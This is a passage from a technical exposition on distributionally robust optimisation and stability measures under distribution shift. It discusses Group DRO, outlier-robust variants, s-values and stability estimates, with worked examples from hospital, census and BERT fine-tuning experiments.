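where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set. The formula describes a game. A learner chooses the parameters, and an adversary then chooses the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which those parameters do worst. An f-divergence ball lets the adversary reweight the records, and a Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move them too.

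Training usually alternates between finding the worst weights for the current parameters and taking a gradient step with those weights held fixed. A gradient step is a small change to the parameters in the direction that lowers the weighted loss fastest. For a KL ball, the worst weights are the exponential tilt derived earlier. For CVaR, the step uses only the fraction $\alpha$ of cases with the highest losses.

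### When DRO returns the ERM classifier

For classification, an f-divergence ball can make this whole procedure pointless, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved. Take the loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so that the risk is the error rate. All errors are then equally useful to the adversary. The cheapest way to raise the error rate is to multiply the weight of every error by one factor and the weight of every correct prediction by another. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate and the radius. For a KL ball of radius $\rho$, an ordinary error rate $e$ rises to the value $e^*>e$ that solves

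$$e^*\ln\frac{e^*}{e}+(1-e^*)\ln\frac{1-e^*}{1-e}=\rho.$$

At $\rho=0.51$, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 10% has a worst-case error rate of 50%, and one with an ordinary error rate of 5% has a worst-case error rate of 38%. The second classifier has the lower worst-case error rate even if all its errors fall on one small group of patients and the first classifier's errors are spread evenly. Ordinary and worst-case error rates rank any two classifiers the same way until the worst-case error rate reaches 100%. So a developer who picks training settings by this worst-case error rate will pick the ones with the lowest ordinary error rate.

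Training itself uses smoother losses, such as cross-entropy, and Hu and colleagues have two further theorems for these. One assumes that the learner knows $P$ exactly and can represent any function. Under those strong conditions, DRO has a solution that predicts the most probable label under $P$ for almost every input, which is also what ERM would do. The other theorem allows finite data and a limited model with a single output score. Any point where DRO training can come to rest is also a resting point of ERM with a steeper loss, meaning one that penalises large mistakes more heavily. DRO may then give a different classifier from ordinary ERM, but it is still a classifier fitted to $P$, and one that reacts more strongly to outliers. (In regression, people often care about the same loss in training and in use, so the steeper loss may bring real robustness.)

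The proofs depend on the adversary's freedom to weight each record separately. Hu and colleagues therefore have the user sort the records into categories and assume that only the proportions of the categories will change, which is subpopulation shift. The adversary must now give every record in a category the same factor. For a χ² ball of small radius the worst-case risk becomes

$$R_P(\theta)+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z p(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta)-R_P(\theta)\big)^2},$$

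where $p(z)$ is the share of category $z$ and $R_z$ the risk on it. Suppose a classifier has error rates of 5% and 15% on two equally common categories. At $\rho=0.25$ its worst case is 12.5%. A classifier with 11% errors on both has a worst case of 11%, so it comes out ahead despite its higher average.

Hu and colleagues trained linear models on eight datasets to withstand changes in class proportions. On the Adult dataset, the worst-case error rate was 30.4% for both ERM and DRO without categories, and 19.1% for DRO with categories. The ordinary error rate rose from 15.3% under ERM to 18.7% under DRO with categories. DRO with categories had the lowest worst-case error rate on seven of the eight datasets. These tests favoured it because they used the same kind and size of shift as the training.

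### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the same idea to large networks with an algorithm called Group DRO. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups in the training data. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so the adversary maximises it by putting all the weight on the worst group. The learner therefore minimises the worst group's risk, $\max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]$. Training requires a group label for every record, but the finished model can be used on new cases without one.

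Putting all the weight on the currently worst group at every step would make training jump from one group to another. Group DRO instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and adjusts them gradually. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, one step goes as follows:

1. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q L_g}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one again.
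2. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta)$.

Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta_q=0.1$, the first step raises the second group's weight from 0.50 to 0.525. If the gap in losses persisted for 20 steps, the weight would reach 0.88. The weight falls again once the second group's loss drops below the first group's. In practice, each step estimates the losses from one example or a small batch. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error after $T$ steps shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. They also report a running time within 5% of ordinary training.

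#### Networks that fit every example

Their main finding is that when networks large enough to classify every training example correctly do poorly on rare groups, it is because they fail to generalise to new members of those groups. Once the training loss is close to zero on every group, the adversary can barely increase it by giving more weight to the worst one.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this with ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to tell blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men, so a network can do well on average by associating blond hair with women. They trained the networks to convergence with standard settings, then with a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters, and then with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all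 the data. Both changes are forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training examples. The accuracies on the worst group of test images were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

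With standard settings, Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA but almost 17 percentage points on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the standard setting as one without improvement in general. Regularisation made the difference between Group DRO and ERM much larger on both datasets, and it made ERM worse on the rare groups. A regularised network can't fit everything, and under ERM it fails on the small groups first. With the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7% even on the training images, against 97.5% for Group DRO. Group DRO lowered average test accuracy by at most about three points in these comparisons.

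Small groups still generalise less well than large ones. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group during training, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. A group with a hundred times as many examples as another gets a tenth of the addition. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

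Sampling every group equally often during training, with no adversary, is much simpler than group DRO and gives most of the benefit on these images. Its worst-group accuracy is 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO after a similar search over settings, and 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM. For convex losses, there is always some fixed set of weights under which the DRO solution is optimal, but for neural networks there may be none. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and any fixed weighting leads to 1.0.

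#### Which conditional shifts a mixture covers

The protection depends on how the developer defines the groups. Sagawa and colleagues combined the label with the suspect attribute, in this case the background, so that waterbirds on land form one group and waterbirds on water another. Changing the proportions of such groups changes how the label depends on the background, which is one kind of conditional shift.

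Groups drawn by ward or hospital allow much less. Suppose patients with certain readings have a 20% chance of sepsis in one ward and a 40% chance in another. Any mixture of the two wards gives a chance between 20% and 40%. If new diagnostic criteria raise the chance to 50% in both wards, next year's distribution lies outside the set, whatever weights the adversary chooses. Conditional shifts like this are likely to be common in hospital records.

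### Outliers and wrong labels

If hospitals have not recorded the attributes that define the relevant groups, developers can instead use CVaR or a χ² ball over individual records. Both put the most weight on the records with the highest losses. Those records may come from patients in a neglected group, but they may equally contain a wrong diagnosis.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that this problem was serious on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. To test whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained a network with ERM, removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 records were gone. DRO was stable and did well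 on the remaining records.

That alone is weak evidence, since removing a fifth of the data, all of it hard to predict, makes the task easier whether or not the records were wrong. In a cleaner second test, they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset, which barely affected ERM's performance but badly hurt that of both DRO methods.

Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), discards the highest losses before applying DRO. With batches of 100 records, an assumed outlier share of $\varepsilon=5\%$ and $\alpha=20\%$, one step of the CVaR version works like this:

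1. Compute the 100 losses and sort them.
2. Ignore the five largest.
3. Take a gradient step on the worst fifth of the other 95, which is 19 records.

The next batch may ignore different kinds of record because the losses change as the network learns. Nothing leaves the dataset permanently.

On COMPAS, accuracy on the worst group was 68.8% for ERM, 68.2% for CVaR and 69.1% for CVaR with DORO. On CelebA, with 16 overlapping groups, the figures were 53.9%, 66.4% and 72.2%. But CVaR's average accuracy on CelebA was 82.8%, against 95.0% for ERM, a much larger drop than with Group DRO.

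The training algorithm used no group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the best network, and the best $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, by accuracy on the worst group. They tried several ways to select a network without group labels and found none satisfactory. A developer who doesn't know the groups could therefore expect worse results than these.

Any filter on losses is also limited, because a wrong label and an unusual patient can both produce a high loss. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a filter that ignores 1% could in principle ignore that whole group. Worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as Zhai and colleagues increased $\varepsilon$, and with $\alpha=0.2$ it was highest at $\varepsilon=0.5\%$.

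Another approach is to choose a set that is less sensitive to extreme losses. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use a Wasserstein set and models whose loss depends on a linear score $w\cdot x$. They assume that the loss is convex and changes by at most $\zeta$ when the score changes by one. Moving a record's inputs by a distance $d$ then changes its loss by at most $\zeta\|w\|d$, so the adversary can add at most $\zeta\|w\|\rho$ to the average loss over the whole dataset. Earlier work had shown that DRO of this kind is equivalent to ERM with a penalty on the size of the parameters, which involves no adversary that could seek out bad records.

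Bad records can still distort the averages that the algorithm computes from the inputs. Li and her coauthors estimate these averages with robust statistics, which limits the influence of any small part of the data. They prove that if someone replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training records with arbitrary data, the model's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$, given enough data with bounded covariance. Reducing the contamination from 4% to 1% halves this bound. The guarantee covers models such as logistic regression. Zhai and colleagues have comparable bounds for the exact minimiser of their objective, but that minimiser is generally hard to find for a neural network.

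### Sets generated or learned from data

Training against shifts that will never occur worsens performance under those that might, so several recent methods try to infer from the data which distributions are plausible.

Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, build the set from diffusion models, which generate data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The training loss measures how well a model does this on real data. Their set contains the distributions generated by all diffusion models whose loss on the training data is no higher than a set limit. A low loss keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ small, up to some approximation terms. This is the reverse of the divergence that defines a KL ball. It is infinite if $Q$ leaves out cases that $P$ contains, but it can stay finite if $Q$ adds new ones. An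 adversary can therefore generate combinations of readings that no past patient had, as long as the generator still reproduces past patients well.

Training alternates between the generator and the predictor. The first stage changes the generator's parameters to produce data that raise the predictor's loss, with a penalty that grows whenever the generator exceeds its budget. The second stage trains the predictor on a dataset drawn from the altered generator.

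Wen and Yang tested the method on renewable energy forecasts, using test data from several regions and years. The mean squared error averaged 0.0163, compared with 0.0288 for DRO with a KL ball, 0.0342 with a Wasserstein ball and 0.0450 for ordinary training. On the hardest test set the errors were 0.0509, 0.0831, 0.0879 and 0.0946, in the same order. Even the KL ball helped considerably in this experiment, which is compatible with the theorems of Hu and colleagues because this is a regression task. These results come from only one forecasting problem. The budget also measures only the fit to past data, so it can't guarantee that the generated cases resemble future ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) extends the approach to other generators, including variational autoencoders, which compress data into a short code and reconstruct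 them from it, and applies it to image classification.

Differences between the sources of training data give some indication of the shifts to expect. Group DRO uses these differences by training for the worst mixture of the sources. But if patients have a mean age of 50 at one hospital and 60 at another, no mixture of the two has a mean age of 62. The plain set of mixtures also has no parameter that a developer can adjust to make it more or less cautious.

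Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, treat each source distribution, and the unknown future one, as an independent draw from a single distribution over distributions. They use a kernel to represent each source as a point, so that the distance between two points is the maximum mean discrepancy between the sources. They fit a ball around the points and take the distributions inside it as the uncertainty set. One parameter controls the ball's size, and they bound the probability that the future distribution falls outside it. They developed the method for decisions with convex losses, such as how much of several products a newsvendor should stock, and assume that future cases lie within the combined support of the sources.

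A hospital could treat each past year as a source. But if its patients had grown steadily older, the assumption of independent draws would be doubtful. Next year would then continue the trend, and the ball around past years might not extend far enough in that direction to include it.

### Language models

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas list pretraining, fine-tuning, pruning and alignment of language models among the uses of DRO. Pretraining is the first, general stage of training on text, fine-tuning trains the pretrained model on a specific task, pruning removes parts of the network, and alignment adjusts the model's behaviour to what people want. Two experiments with BERT, an early language model, give detailed comparisons for fine-tuning.

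Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 206,175 sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset to predict whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nobody" often appear in contradictions, so the researchers split the pairs into six groups by label and by whether they contained such a word. The smallest group had 1,521 pairs, which contained a negation word and were labelled "implies".

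When BERT was trained until it fitted almost every example, its worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with Group DRO. A stronger penalty on the parameters didn't help. With early stopping, ERM reached 66.0% and Group DRO 77.7%, though Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 points lower than ERM's. Sampling the groups equally, which had worked well on images, gave 64.8%, lower than ERM in the same comparison. The model seems to have concentrated on the rare group and done worse on the others.

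Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments, using 269,038 training examples without group labels. Over five runs, the average accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, with 95% confidence intervals, was 64.6% (±2.5 points) for ERM, 63.9% (±4.4) for CVaR and 68.0% (±2.1) for CVaR with DORO. The gain from DORO is therefore modest and uncertain, and CVaR alone showed no gain. Both experiments concern classifiers with one correct label per text. In preference tuning, which trains a model on people's choices between possible answers, disagreement between people is part of the data, and giving more weight to high-loss examples may concentrate training on that disagreement.

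### A comparison on hospital records

The largest gains so far come from datasets in which an obvious shortcut separates the groups. Hospital data may be different. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared DRO with simpler training on five prediction tasks from three databases. Three tasks used records of 212,140 hospital patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, or readmission within 30 days. The other two predicted deaths among 21,139 and 30,680 intensive-care patients. The researchers formed groups by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

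Their baseline was ERM on all patients together. They compared it with training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, selecting the model with the best result on its worst group, and using five versions of DRO. These alternatives rarely did better than the baseline overall, on the worst group or on any particular group. For deaths in hospital, the only improvement from DRO was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90. When the groups were age bands, DRO made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

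Part of the difficulty is that losses aren't directly comparable across groups. In that cohort 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, but only 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. Even a model that gives every patient the death rate of their age band has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.17 on the older group and 0.04 on the younger. An adversary that weights groups by raw loss will therefore put more weight on the oldest patients even if the model predicts as well for them as it can. The baseline had the same AUROC, 0.73, for patients aged 18 to 30 as for those aged 75 to 90, but the youngest group's low death rate keeps its loss small. One of the five versions of DRO subtracts the loss that each group's outcome rate alone would produce. It did the least damage when the groups were age bands, but it didn't consistently beat ERM either.

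The results probably differ from those on Waterbirds because the groups do badly for different reasons. A network that relies on the background could classify a waterbird on land correctly by looking at the bird, and extra weight on that group can teach it to do so. If the records of some patients are few or lack the information that determines the outcome, extra weight can't supply what is missing. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for such groups may require collecting more data or reducing the noise in the prediction problem. Their test patients came from the same databases as the training patients, so the comparison doesn't rule out that DRO would help under a shift over time.

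## Stability: the smallest shift that breaks a model

To compute a worst-case risk, someone has to choose how large a shift to guard against. Few people at the hospital could say whether next year's KL divergence from past years will be 0.05 or 0.5. They would find it easier to say how bad the model would have to get before they stopped using it. Stability starts from that limit, a risk threshold $y$, and gives the size of the smallest shift that pushes the model's risk up to it:

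$$\inf_Q\big\{\,d(Q,P)\;:\;R_Q(\theta)\ge y\,\big\}.$$

The certificate $\alpha^*$ for worst-case subpopulations is one such measure, with the subpopulation's share of the data standing for the size of the shift.

The same reasoning applies to scientific findings. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, compare it with an old argument about smoking. An unrecorded hormone could have explained the link with lung cancer only if its influence were unrealistically large, so the finding was credible.

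### Two other uses of the word

Learning theorists use "stability" for a property of a training algorithm. Bousquet and Elisseeff, in *Stability and Generalization* (2002), call an algorithm stable if removing or replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's loss on any case. They prove that if the largest possible change shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, the average training loss is close to the risk under $P$. The theorem covers new cases from $P$ but not from $Q$. A heavily penalised linear model can be very stable in this sense and still depend entirely on a spurious feature.

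"Stable learning" is a family of training methods that reweight the training examples until the features are uncorrelated. To see why this could help, suppose that the risk of sepsis depends only on body temperature and is high when the temperature is very high or very low. A linear model can't fit that U-shape. If nurses flag patients with unusual temperatures for a second measurement, the model will use the flag to compensate, and its predictions will go wrong when the flagging policy changes. If the examples are reweighted so that the flag is independent of temperature, the flag no longer helps predict sepsis, and its coefficient falls to zero.

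Shen and colleagues, in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2020), use a classifier to find the weights. They shuffle each column of the data separately, which destroys the correlations between features, and train the classifier to tell shuffled records from real ones. Real records that resemble shuffled ones get more weight. Cui and Athey (2022) connect this to causal inference, where researchers reweight patients so that treated and untreated groups are alike in other respects.

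The weights make estimates noisier. Suppose that among 100 patients, 40 have both an unusual temperature and a flag, 40 have neither, and 20 have only one of the two. To make the features independent, each of the 20 needs a weight of 2.5 and each of the other 80 a weight of 0.625. A weighted average is then about as noisy as a plain average over 64 patients. If the two features always occurred together, no weights would separate them. The method assumes that the label's dependence on the features that matter stays the same, so it doesn't protect against new diagnostic criteria.

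### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure how easily a shift could reverse a statistical finding. Let $t(P)$ be a number that describes the distribution, such as an average treatment effect or the slope of a regression line, and let the finding be its sign. The s-value is

$$s=\sup_{Q:\;t(Q)=0} e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

It lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means a tiny shift would bring $t$ to zero, so high values are bad.

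If $t$ is the mean of a single variable $Z$, the search over all distributions reduces to a search over one number:

$$s=\inf_\lambda \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big].$$

This follows from the exponential tilt in the KL dual. For any $Q$ under which $Z$ has mean zero, and for any $\lambda$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is at least $-\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda Z}]$. The two are equal when $Q$ is $P$ reweighted in proportion to $e^{\lambda Z}$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that $Z$ has mean zero under $Q$.

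Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by one point in 80% of patients and worsens it by one point in the other 20%. The average effect reaches zero when the two kinds of patient are equally common. The KL divergence of an even split from the 80/20 split is 0.223, as in the earlier example with coins, and $e^{-0.223}=0.8$. The formula gives the same value, since the minimum of $0.8e^{\lambda}+0.2e^{-\lambda}$ is $2\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}=0.8$.

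Based on their own experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a warning, though they add that the right threshold depends on the shifts one expects. This standard is demanding. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the s-value is $e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$, which exceeds 0.6 whenever the mean is within about one standard deviation of zero. With 10,000 patients, a mean of 0.2 standard deviations is 20 standard errors from zero, so its p-value is tiny, but its s-value is 0.98. Adding patients would lower the p-value further but would not change the s-value.

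Often only some aspects of a population are likely to change. A directional s-value lets the distribution of chosen variables $E$ shift and holds everything else fixed given $E$:

$$s_E=\inf_\lambda\mathbb{E}_P\Big[e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[Z\mid E]}\Big].$$

If the drug helps 80% of patients at every age, its directional s-value for age is 0, because no change in the age mix can remove the average benefit.

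#### Anscombe's quartet

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four sets of eleven points that look completely different but have almost the same regression line. In all four the slope is 0.5 and its p-value is 0.00217. Gupta and Rothenhäusler computed s-values for the slope, first for any shift and then for a shift in $x$ alone:

| Set | Shape of the data | s-value, any shift | s-value, shift in $x$ |
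|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scatter around a rising line | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | A curve that rises and then bends down | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A nearly exact line and one outlier | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Ten points at one $x$ and one far to the right | 0 | 0 |

In set 2, the curve bends down at the right-hand end, so putting more weight there flattens the line. In set 1, a shift in $x$ alone does not change the line because the relation is the same everywhere. The p-values do not reflect this difference.

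The s-values of 0 need more careful interpretation. In set 4 the whole slope comes from a single point at $x=19$, so most statisticians would call it fragile. Its s-value is 0 because that point lies above all the others, which keeps the slope positive under any reweighting of these eleven points. The KL divergence excludes the most worrying shift, a second point at $x=19$ with a much lower $y$.

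The s-value of zero for set 3 doesn't fit the definition. The outlier, at $x=13$, lies well above its neighbour at $x=14$, and putting half the weight on each gives a steeply falling line. Some milder reweighting must therefore give a flat line, which implies an s-value of at least $2/11$, or about 0.18. Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that for quantities such as regression slopes, the search can stop at a local optimum. That may have happened here.

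#### A job-training programme

They also computed directional s-values for an American employment programme of the 1970s, which randomly assigned 722 people to training or a control group. The estimated effect on earnings was \$820, with a standard error of \$492. A change in the mix of ages, education levels or earlier earnings alone could have reversed its sign.

Then they split the participants into two subsets, defined by earlier researchers, that differed in several recorded characteristics. The estimated effect was \$1,637 in one and −\$848 in the other, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. To predict the effect in the first subset, they took data mostly from the second and reweighted them to match the first subset's average age, education and earlier earnings. The reweighted estimate had a smaller error than the unadjusted one. In December, a hospital could use directional s-values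 in the same way to decide which facts about January's patients to collect first.

### The stability of a model's risk

Namkoong and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a model's loss, or to the cost $R$ of running any system:

$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P):\mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge y\big\}=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda y-\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]\big\}.$$

A higher $I_y$ means a more stable model. The quantity $e^{-I_y}$ is the s-value for the mean of $R-y$. The smallest shift that breaks the model is again an exponential tilt, with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda^* R}$, where $\lambda^*$ makes the mean of $R$ equal $y$. An evaluator can inspect the tilted distribution to see which cases gain the most weight.

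Take models A and B from the discussion of worst-case risk and a threshold of $y=0.35$. A has a loss of 0.6 on 10% of people and 0.1 on the rest, so its risk reaches 0.35 when the badly served group grows to 50%:

$$I_{0.35}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx0.51.$$

The dual gives the same number at $\lambda^*=2\ln 9\approx4.4$. B has a loss of 0.2 on everyone, so no reweighting can raise its average loss to 0.35, and its stability is infinite.

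The result depends on the threshold. At $y=0.2$, B is already at the limit and its stability is zero, while A still tolerates a KL divergence of 0.044. B would be unbreakable for a hospital that can accept a risk of 0.21 but unusable for one that can accept only 0.19. Plotting stability against the threshold makes such jumps visible.

#### Why high thresholds need more data

To estimate $I_y$, one replaces the expectation in the dual with an average over $n$ records and searches for the best $\lambda$. Namkoong and colleagues studied how fast the error of this estimate falls. They considered costs with no upper limit whose chance of exceeding $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-\sigma t}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks at the rate

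$$n^{-\min\left(\frac12,\;\frac{\alpha}{\sigma y}\right)},$$

where $\alpha$, a number between ½ and 1, describes the shape of the tail. They also proved that no other estimator has a better rate over this class of distributions.

For low thresholds the rate is the usual $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. When $\sigma y$ reaches $4\alpha$, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$ and halving the error takes sixteen times as much. A higher threshold needs a stronger tilt, and under a strong tilt the average of $e^{\lambda R}$ depends almost entirely on the few records with the largest $R$. Values of $R$ above the largest in the sample also matter, and the sample contains no information about them. If even $\sigma$ is uncertain, the best possible rate can drop to $1/\ln n$, so halving the error reached with a thousand records would take a million.

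An error rate can't exceed 1, so for losses like this, which have an upper limit, the ordinary convergence rate applies again in large samples. The practical problem remains if the threshold is close to the highest loss, because few records have losses that high.

#### Three models of doctor visits

Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on the US National Health Interview Survey. They imagined an analyst in 2015 who wants to predict, from 396 variables, whether a low-income person has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. They trained three classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and LightGBM (which builds trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones).

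They allowed only the distribution of ten core variables to change, including sex, health status, employment and the number of home visits by health workers. As with $W_\alpha$, this required an auxiliary model to estimate each model's error rate at given values of those variables. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times LightGBM's own.

| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
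| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

An analyst who went by test error would have chosen LightGBM. On survey data from the years up to 2018, its accuracy fell substantially while the other two models' accuracy held steady, and AUROC followed a similar pattern. Namkoong and colleagues traced the failure to LightGBM relying too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a good deal over the years.

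So the measure identified LightGBM as the worst model from 2015 data alone, at every threshold the researchers tried between 28% and 50%. It did less well on the other two models. The random forest scored 0.26 below logistic regression and only 0.07 above LightGBM, yet it performed about as well as logistic regression in later years. The researchers suggest that the measure may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons. It probably also mattered that home visits were among the ten variables, because an analyst who left them out would have measured stability against a different set of shifts.

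#### A queue with three kinds of job

Their other experiment simulates a server that handles three types of job, where a job's cost grows with the square of its time in the system. They compared three scheduling policies: first come, first served; a neural network trained by reinforcement learning; and a classical rule that serves the job with the highest product of current cost growth and service speed.

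Across 100,000 runs under the training conditions, the network had the lowest average cost, at 1,869, compared with 1,904 for the classical rule and 2,337 for first come, first served. At a threshold of about twice the network's average cost, stability was 0.225 for the network, 0.236 for the classical rule and 0.108 for first come, first served. The classical rule's lead over the network is tiny at this threshold but grows at higher ones.

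The researchers then simulated five shifts, including a sudden rise in arrivals, a gradual slowdown in service, and arrivals that rise and fall in cycles. The classical rule performed much better than the network, even though it kept using the old service speeds. This agrees with the stability ranking, but a difference of 0.011 would have been weak evidence beforehand. The classical rule is also known in theory to be robust to surges in demand, and several of the shifts involved more arrivals.

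### Corrupted inputs as well as reweighting

Model B's infinite stability depends on the restriction that no new cases can appear, as does the zero for Anscombe's fourth set. If new cases with a loss of 1 can appear, as in the earlier contamination example, B's risk reaches 0.35 once they make up 19% of patients, while A's doesn't reach 0.35 until they make up 24%.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let records move as well as change weight. Every record starts with weight 1. Moving it from $\hat z$ to $z$ and changing its weight to $w$ costs

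$$\theta_1\,w\,d(z,\hat z)+\theta_2\,(w\ln w-w+1),$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between the old and new inputs. (Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are prices that the evaluator sets and have nothing to do with the model's parameters.) The weights must still average 1, and changing a label costs infinitely much. The stability of the model is the lowest average cost that brings its weighted loss up to the threshold. An infinite $\theta_1$ forbids movement and leads back to the KL measures of Gupta and Rothenhäusler and of Namkoong and colleagues. An infinite $\theta_2$ forbids reweighting, so that only corrupted inputs count.

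For a given pressure $h\ge0$, one can construct the most damaging distribution as follows:

1. Move each record to the inputs where $h$ times the loss, minus $\theta_1$ times the distance moved, is largest. Call that largest value $v$.
2. Give the record a weight proportional to $e^{v/\theta_2}$.
3. Raise $h$ until the weighted loss reaches the threshold.

Nobody can solve the first step exactly for a neural network, so Blanchet and colleagues approximate the solution with several gradient steps, as in adversarial training. If these gradient steps miss the worst inputs, the estimated stability is too high.

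Consider a classifier that has an error rate of 10% and counts as broken at 30%. Breaking it by reweighting alone takes a KL divergence of 0.154, which counts as a shift of 0.038 at $\theta_2=0.25$. Suppose another 20% of the records lie close to the boundary between the two classes, at a squared distance of 0.1. Pushing them across it also breaks the model, and counts as a shift of only $0.2\times0.1=0.02$ at $\theta_1=1$, so corruption breaks this model with a smaller shift than reweighting does. At a squared distance of 0.25, corruption would take a shift of 0.05, and reweighting would take the smaller one. Combining the two can take a smaller shift than either alone. Which weakness the measure reveals therefore depends on the values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and on the units in which the evaluator records the inputs.

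#### Income prediction

Blanchet and colleagues applied the measure to models that used census survey data from California to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They trained small neural networks on 2,000 people using either ERM, adversarial training (which alters the inputs during training to raise the loss) or tilted ERM (which emphasises high-loss examples through the same exponential formula as the KL dual). Both alternatives produced markedly more stable networks than ERM. Adversarial training was better when the measure put a low penalty on corruption, and tilted ERM was better when it put a low penalty on reweighting. They found a similar pattern for health insurance and for deaths among Brazilian COVID-19 patients.

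This is roughly what one would expect, because each method trains against one half of the measure. The threshold was also extreme, at a cross-entropy loss of 3.0, whereas a model that gives both answers a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The comparison shows that the calculation behaves as intended, but it uses no data from another state or year. The estimates also varied more from run to run when movement was heavily penalised, mostly because of random sampling. Blanchet and colleagues relate this to the statistical difficulty that Namkoong and colleagues had proved.

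A variant of the measure lets only one input shift, which shows how sensitive a model is to that feature. For income, a logistic regression and a neural network were both about 82–83% accurate, but the logistic regression was less sensitive to its inputs. For health insurance, the neural network was both more accurate (71% against 67%) and less sensitive.

The indicator for "American Indian" was one of the most sensitive features in both income models at a threshold of 40% errors. Blanchet and colleagues therefore checked accuracy by racial group and found that the neural network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate on the worst group. They then applied adversarial training to the "American Indian" indicator alone. On 5,000 further people, this gave better accuracy on the worst group than ERM or adversarial training on all the racial features. Few of the 2,000 people in the training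 data can have been American Indian, so the sensitivity may partly reflect a poorly estimated coefficient. Even so, the measure helped reveal a weakness that was not visible in the average accuracy, and it required no shifted data.

### Robust satisficing

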